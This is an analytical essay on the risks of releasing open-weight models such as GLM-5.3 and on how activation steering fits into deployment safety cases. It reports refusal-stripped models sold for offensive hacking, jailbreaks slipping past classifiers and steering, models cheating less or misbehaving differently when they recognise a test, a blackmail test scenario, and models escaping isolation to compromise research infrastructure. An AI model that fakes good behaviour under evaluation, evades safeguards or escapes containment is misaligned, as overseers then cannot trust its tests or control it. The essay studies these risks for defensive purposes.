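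Vetted access for defenders would solve only part of this problem, because a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval, and vetting tends to favour large, well-known organisations. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need these tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control who gets them. Low prices matter to such teams, but attackers get the same prices. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

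Developers should ask which of these benefits require the new model's weights. GLM-5.2 was sufficient for Hugging Face, so that experience supports releasing GLM-5.2 more strongly than it supports releasing a more dangerous successor. Privacy and independence require a capable open-weight model, but often not the most capable one. The most capable model may well be necessary for research on how the newest abilities arise and for defence against attackers who already have an equally strong model.

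### Four ways to release a model

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do later | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Publish a better version and hope people switch | The model adds little to what attackers have, or the benefits clearly outweigh the addition |
| Delay | Vetted partners now, anyone later | Cancel, until the weights are out | Defenders or testers have a definite job to finish |
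| Vetted access | Organisations the developer has checked | Revoke access, if the model stays on its servers | The people who need the dangerous ability are mostly defenders |
| Hosting only | Any customer, behind safeguards | Update safeguards, ban users, withdraw the model | The weights would add serious harm, and most users can do without them |

Developers can combine these options. A company might host its full model, give security firms access with fewer safeguards, and publish a smaller model or one trained on filtered data. Sending weights to partners is riskier than letting them use the model on the developer's servers, because a single leak has the same effect as a full release.

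A developer should not count on tamper-resistant training to move a model from the bottom row to the top, because determined users can still get past the best current defences.

### The release of GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and withholds the weights |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 31 August | A start-up launches a commercial version with its refusals removed |
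| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests |
| Early October | Hugging Face removes one altered copy |

Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's hacking ability. The company first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for such a delay.

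Z.ai described several layers of protection. One system would screen risky requests, another would monitor the model's work, and the model had also been trained to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

Z.ai also said that it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It can do this on its own servers, but the restriction could work for public weights only if they lacked those capabilities, and later tests found that they had them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and that the security company Irregular recorded its strongest result yet from an open model. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement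 that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

The GLM-5.3 licence did little to fill the gap. It requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The condition covers a few very large companies, which already have security departments, but exempts a small firm that sells an altered copy.

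Such a firm appeared three days after the release. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed, for offensive hacking, security testing and tests of AI agents. It still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. The company's customers appear to be developers who find mainstream models too cautious. According to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), the product helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

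Hardware requirements kept some people from running the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop, and calls the barrier brutal. This barrier does not stop a criminal group that can rent a server, or a customer of the start-up, who needs no hardware. Z.ai's model card records 410,074 downloads in one month, but automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the number of people is certainly smaller.

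On these figures, it seems Z.ai should have kept GLM-5.3 on its servers for longer, with vetted access for defenders. The model was much better at building attacks than other open-weight models, its safeguards were weak, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already offered privacy and independence. Waiting would have given people more time to fix software, even if another laboratory might have released something similar within months, which is the main argument against waiting.

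### What a delay can achieve

Defenders can use a delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it, which often takes longer than two weeks. A two-week delay added to a lag of 4 to 7 months lengthens the time for preparation by only 7% to 12%.

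A two-week delay would allow a preliminary outside assessment if testing starts at once, but probably not a complete one. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two institutes seem to have produced first results within eleven days. A full assessment takes longer. With GLM-5.2, CAISI finished its work 22 days after the model's release.

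Strengthening refusals is the least useful way to spend the time. Z.ai had two weeks to do this, and GLM-5.3's safeguards were still easy to bypass.

Waiting has a further value because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published. Suppose it believes a release has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm. Three months of testing would show which is true, but the delay would lose 2 units of benefit if the release is good.

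| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Test, then release only if the result is good | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 |
| Test, then release whatever the result | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 60 = −5.6 |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows differ for a reason that applies to any delay. Testing has value only if a bad result would stop the release. If the developer will publish anyway, the delay loses the early benefits without reducing the harm, unless defenders use the time to prepare. Z.ai announced the approximate release date together with the delay, which suggests it did not expect its tests to change the decision. Another developer could state in advance which findings would lead it to cancel the release, and let outside testers judge whether those findings have occurred.

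Every ability seems to reach open models eventually, so better security is needed in any case, and delaying a particular release by several months gives some time to prepare. Some critics think even a long delay misses the point. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desk at home. But Uren's argument is about hacking, where defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because nobody can protect people against a new disease in a few weeks.

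### Websites that host altered models

After a release, the websites that distribute models have more influence over altered copies than the developer does. Hugging Face listed about 600 models with their refusals removed in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) counted over 6,500 in July using a wider set of labels (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 11 November). Both figures count uploads, many of which are different versions of the same few models.

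Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do all of this, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. Whether the policy applies therefore depends on the maker's intention, which Hugging Face mostly has to infer from the model's description.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled as altered for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting certain conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also remained online with descriptions that openly advertised offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's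 questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

If hosts decide which models to remove by their labels, an uploader can keep a model online by renaming it. A rule based on measured behaviour would be harder to evade, but it would also apply to copies that researchers and security teams use legitimately. Developers also need such copies to measure what their own models can do.

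People who have worked on the technique disagree about how much the website should worry. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals and calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair description, and most people who want such a model probably don't plan to hurt anyone. But a model that answers any request and can build a working browser attack is dangerous in the hands of someone who does. Andrew Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction in 2024, said he felt "a bit torn".

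Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made a more practical argument. Determined criminals can remove the refusals themselves, but it takes some effort, and a website that offers thousands of finished copies saves everyone else the trouble. Taking a model down can't affect copies that people have already downloaded or that other websites host. It would mainly hinder people with little skill or patience. How much harm that prevents depends on how many attackers are like that, and the case of the hacker in Addis Ababa suggests that some are.

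### Laws and codes

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 53 of its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties unless they have "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

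Article 55 requires developers of those models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, to reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft. Developers who publish the weights still have all of these duties. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, developers should use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For open weights, testing only the shipped version would not be enough to show that the safeguards meet this standard. The code does not forbid developers to publish weights, but one of its example measures is staged access, which can include not offering the weights for download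 at first.

The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and according to Lawfare the order disclaims any licensing requirement. 商傳媒 reports that the framework does not cover open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose the framework's details. An American developer of open-weight models should therefore ask the government what it expects rather than treat the reported exemption as settled.

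If the framework does leave out open weights, the priorities are odd. The government would check hosted models early, even though their operators can still withdraw them, but would not do the same for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

People who alter models have few duties under either system. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result would normally fall far below the threshold. A company that used a large amount of computing power to make the same model safer could exceed it.

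The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much the change might add to the model's abilities, but a poor measure of how much it weakens its safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained after the start-up's launch that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Anyone who uses an altered model to break into a computer can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, but only after the attack.

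## Judging steering in a deployment safety case

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers still has to convince someone, such as its board or a regulator, that the safeguards are good enough. It can do this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

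OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal that AI companies have yet to reach. It says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

In a safety case, steering can either be one of the safeguards in the deployed system, or the developer can use it during testing to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

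### How a misuse safety case works

The simplest safety case is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm. This argument doesn't involve steering. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out an argument of this second kind. Their hypothetical developer sells access to an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The case divides one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. These claims matter most for steering:

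| Claim | Main evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| C0. The assistant does not add more than an agreed amount of risk, T | The claims below |
| C1. Only one route to large-scale harm matters | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| C2. With safeguards in place and policies followed, risk from that route stays below T | Attacks by a red team, a calculation that turns the results into risk, and a promise to fix problems within a month |
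| Part of C2. The model behaves in tests as it does with real users | Arguments that it has no motive to fake good behaviour here and could not do so reliably |
| C3. The safeguards stay in place | The developer's policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

The red team is a group of people paid to get past the safeguards. Each member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get useful answers. The calculation then treats safeguards as a delay:

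**p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

Here p is an attacker's chance of success after a given time, r is the number of harmful requests answered, Q is the number of such requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. With the safeguards, attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up before they do.

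Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting 20 days and half 60, and each day of useful work requires two more days of evasion. A 60-day attempt then yields 20 days of useful work from the assistant. A 20-day attempt yields less than seven, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks.

| Situation | Success in a 20-day attempt | Success in a 60-day attempt | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
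|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.1 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

By this measure, the value of a steering control is the extra time a red team needs to evade the safeguards. If the red team needs 40 days without steering and 41 with it, the control contributes almost nothing, no matter how many more benchmark requests the steered model refuses.

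Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say this kind of case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, since an attacker who finds one jailbreak may cause the harm before the developer can respond.

### What a steering safeguard has to show

The red team in the example is much stronger than the attackers in published steering experiments, which mostly used existing jailbreaks. Its members know how the safeguards work and earn large sums for beating them. After release, they can search for months and buy jailbreaks on the dark web. The developer should tell the red team that a steering vector is in use and preferably let it see when the trigger turns on. A second team of similar skill should attack the same model without steering, because the difference in how long the two teams take to succeed is the delay that steering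 adds. One team can't run both tests, since it would use what it learned in the first to speed up the second.

The developer also has to show that the vector creates no new weakness. The tests for lost refusals and false refusals cover the model itself, but steering could also interfere with the safeguards around it. In the example, one classifier checks each request and another checks the request together with the reply. The system logs what the classifiers block, bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data.

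Steering can hide a jailbreak that gets past the first classifier. Without steering, the model would write a harmful reply, which the second classifier would block and log. If steering makes the model refuse instead, the second classifier may find nothing to block, so the user can keep rewording the request without risking a ban, and the developer doesn't learn about the jailbreak. The developer could fix this by logging every request that turns on the steering and counting it towards a ban.

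If a service uses more than one model, its operator would need a steering vector and a full set of tests for every model that might answer, because a vector built from one model's activations may not work in another. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's attack tests on the later Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026).

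Model updates are another problem. The developer in the example updates the assistant every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks, but the steering vector was calculated from the old weights. Fine-tuning had very uneven effects on the steering that Glass and colleagues built into weights, and it may affect a vector added at run time just as unpredictably. Recalculating the vector takes minutes, but repeating the red team's work takes weeks. A practical compromise is to run a short, fixed set of jailbreaks after each update, withdraw the update if the results get worse, and have the red team keep attacking the current version.

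The operator also has to know that the control is running. A new version of the software that serves the model could leave out the steering code without causing an error. The model would still answer ordinary requests normally, and the difference would show only in its responses to harmful ones.

One solution is to test each server with requests that the model usually refuses only when steered. Suppose the steered model refuses 90% of them and the unsteered model 30%. If the operator sends ten requests and raises an alarm when the model refuses fewer than seven, the check will miss an absent vector about 1% of the time and give a false alarm about as often.

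The service should stop if the control fails. OpenAI has a system for its research models, called Control Room, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, output from OpenAI's most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

A developer can avoid much of this work by leaving steering out of the risk calculation. If the red team shows that risk stays below T with the vector switched off, steering can provide an extra margin without the safety case depending on it. The developer would still have to show that adding the vector does no harm.

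### Steering alongside other safeguards

GovAI's August 2026 survey covers five practices. Two of them, filtering training data and post-training techniques, act on the model. Monitoring and access control act on how people use it, and the fifth practice is testing before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar combination of alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. OpenAI also has outside parties test its protections against misuse.

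Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers and vetted access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers on the public version, Fable, that block risky exchanges on subjects such as cybersecurity. Mythos is still available only to vetted users, and Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

None of these accounts names activation steering as a safeguard in a deployed product. Companies don't disclose every control, so some may use steering. But a developer that wants to rely on it can't cite these products as precedent.

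Anthropic says that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and paddo reports that they lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points in tasks unrelated to hacking. A steering control could be useful if it let an operator loosen the classifiers without letting more harmful answers through. The operator would have to test the two together to see whether it does.

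Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and a steering control misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.5% get past both. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general formula is:

missed by both = missed by the classifier × share of those misses that also get past steering

| Share of the classifier's misses that get past steering | Missed by both | Harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests |
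|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5% | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

In the last row, the classifier would have caught every harmful answer that steering prevents. The individual rates are the same in all three rows, so the safety case needs the joint rate, measured with both controls running.

The difference grows when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts give an attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once when the joint rate is 0.5%, and a 64% chance when it is 5%.

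Steering and a classifier are unlikely to fail fully independently, because a jailbreak that disguises a request from the classifier may also disguise it from the steering trigger. Their failures probably overlap most when the classifier reads the same activations as the trigger. A classifier that checks the finished reply has a better chance of catching what steering misses, because its input includes the harmful text.

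Measuring the overlap takes a large number of requests. A test with 1,000 harmful requests would produce only about 50 classifier misses. Even if steering stopped all 50, the true share getting past it could still be as high as about 6%, which would put the joint rate at 0.3%. The red team can provide a larger sample by collecting requests that have already got past the classifier. It should then try to adapt them to get past the steering too, as a real attacker would.

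The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers are exploring structured documents that consider how controls work together as well as individually. Reviewers should check whether a test covered individual controls or the combination. For example, three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

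### Steering a model that recognises tests

These measurements depend on the model behaving in tests as it does with real users. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to believe that it does. They argued that a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause harm, and that the models of early 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

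The second reason is weaker now. Anthropic's reviewers look inside its models for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

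peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change. In a task that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But if a model also refuses more often when it recognises a test, a red team will overestimate how long real attackers need.

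Developers have used steering to check whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour. They build a vector from texts that describe a test and texts that describe real use, then subtract it while the model runs. If the vector tracks test awareness, the model should then behave more as it would with real users. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Anthropic used steering experiments in both its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* and its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*. Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a test-awareness vector. Suppressing test awareness also increased misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to the commentary *Anthropic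 Published Yudkowsky's Case*.

These increases could mean that the models behaved well before because they recognised the tests. But the vectors may also have weakened refusals directly, which would make the models cooperate more with misuse. Li and colleagues found that vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal could greatly change how often jailbreaks succeeded.

A developer can check for this by comparing the test-awareness vector with the refusal direction. If they overlap, the developer can remove the overlap and repeat the experiment. If the increase disappears, weakened refusals probably caused it. An increase that remains is stronger evidence of test awareness, but not conclusive, because the removal may be incomplete.

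### Control vectors

Researchers can also steer the model with control vectors that should have no effect on test awareness. AISI's Model Transparency team did this when it repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. The main results are in Smith's article, which is AI-generated.

One control vector came from two sentences that differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector made from Anthropic's contrast between tests and real use. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it and often made the model say it was being tested.

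The effects also did not always grow with steering strength. Some vectors made GLM-5 mention tests less often and also made it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention them. If test awareness had been holding back the blackmail, misbehaviour in those runs should have become more likely. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

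Random directions are an easier control to beat. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied how much a comparison with random directions proves, using a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. The study compared this vector with three kinds of control, adjusting the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's answers to neutral prompts by about the same amount. The sycophancy vector had an average effect of 4.2 on the study's scale.

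| Control | How the team made it | 95% of effects were below | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction | 2.3 | 0 of 320 |
| Common activations | A random mix of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.8 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled pairs | The original pairs of examples, with a random selection swapped round | 4.1 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector clearly beat the random directions but failed the study's strict test against the shuffled pairs. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any particular vector. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. That is 0.014 for a Qwen3 14B activation, which has 5,120 dimensions, and Luo and colleagues measured the same value. Most random directions therefore overlap very little with any direction the model uses to produce an answer.

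Vectors made from shuffled pairs can be too hard a test, because many of them still resemble the real vector. A quarter had a cosine similarity with it above 0.5, and the four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. If the real vector doesn't clearly outperform them, that does not prove it changed the wrong thing. The study covered sycophancy, not test awareness, but the geometry applies to any vector in a model of this size. A safety case that compares a test-awareness vector only with random directions relies on an easy test.

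Vectors from meaningful but unrelated sentences, such as the one about the book, are a better choice, and a developer needs many of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0 of 100 runs without steering and in 8 of 100 with test awareness suppressed. If 20 unrelated vectors each lead to 0 to 2 bad runs per 100, the increase is probably specific to the test-awareness vector. If their counts range from 0 to 12, the experiment provides little evidence about test awareness.

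### Checking whether awareness fell

A developer also needs to know whether the vector reduced test awareness. One check is whether the vector can be used to identify tests unlike those used to build it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores each prompt by measuring how far each token's activation lies along the vector and averaging the results. It then computes the AUROC, which is the probability that a random prompt from one group, such as tests, scores higher than a random prompt from the other. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

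The paper compares layers by how far this score is from 0.5, so 0.1 counts as much as 0.9. That is reasonable for finding where a model represents test awareness, but in steering, a score of 0.1 means the vector points the wrong way on the new prompts, and subtracting it could make the model more aware of being tested. Even a score of 0.9 shows only that the vector detects tests. Subtracting it could still change other things besides test awareness.

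Another check turns activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On Opus 4.6, some descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions were more common for test transcripts than for real traffic, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

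A developer could apply this method to a steered model to see whether the signs of awareness had faded. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details, and the researchers say they cannot check the descriptions against the model's real beliefs, which nobody can observe.

It may be better to make tests that models don't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The models could not reliably tell these tests from real use. This approach doesn't change the activations, so it avoids the side effects of steering. However, the developer has to check whether each new model can recognise the tests, because later models may notice clues that earlier ones missed.

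Given these problems, steering is more useful for finding bad behaviour than for ruling it out. If a steered model starts to help with misuse, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if the cause is unclear. Good behaviour from a steered model is much weaker evidence of safety, because the vector may not have removed the model's awareness that it is being tested, or may have suppressed the bad behaviour by accident. A safety case should not rely on this result alone to show how the model behaves in realistic conditions. Anthropic says that finding the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging".

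### Open weights and stolen weights

A steering control can't support any claim about people who run the model themselves, because they can leave out the steering vector. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, publishing the weights would make claim C3 false on the day of release, so their example covers only hosted models.

The developer of an open-weight model has to argue instead that the model could not do serious harm even without its refusals, or that society could withstand the misuse. To support the second argument, Clymer and colleagues suggest measures such as using AI to find and fix flaws in important software quickly. These reduce the attacker's chance of success, or the damage from a successful attack, but don't make the safeguards harder to evade.

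Steering against test awareness, as in AISI's experiment on GLM-5, is different because the person running the test applies the vector and has no reason to leave it out.

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, they can run it without the steering vector, the classifiers or the account bans, just as they could with an open-weight model. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommended strong information security around model weights for this reason. The developer's promise to fix problems within a month also can't protect against misuse of a stolen copy, because the developer can't update or withdraw it.

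In the earlier example, the assistant added 0.1 successful attacks per year with safeguards and 0.6 without. If p is the probability that attackers have a stolen copy during the year, the total is:

added risk = (1 − p) × 0.1 + p × 0.6

| Probability of theft | Added risk with the current safeguards | Added risk with perfect safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
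| 25% | 0.23 | 0.15 |

If the agreed limit T is 0.15, the current safeguards are adequate only while the probability of theft stays below 10%. At 25%, even perfect safeguards would only just meet the limit, so the developer would gain more from protecting the weights than from improving its steering. The danger is also greater than this calculation suggests, because a stolen copy remains usable in later years and the thief could publish it.

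Clymer and colleagues supported C3 by judging that no actor outside the developer was likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But the threat can also come from inside. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that in 2026, during internal hacking tests, the company's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not describe any theft of weights, but a developer can no longer assume that only people will try to break into its network.

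A reviewer should therefore ask who can copy the weights, how the developer would notice an attempt to steal them, and whether outside experts have tested the defenses by attempting a theft. The same questions apply to any cloud company or partner that holds a copy, because an attacker can target whichever copy is least protected.
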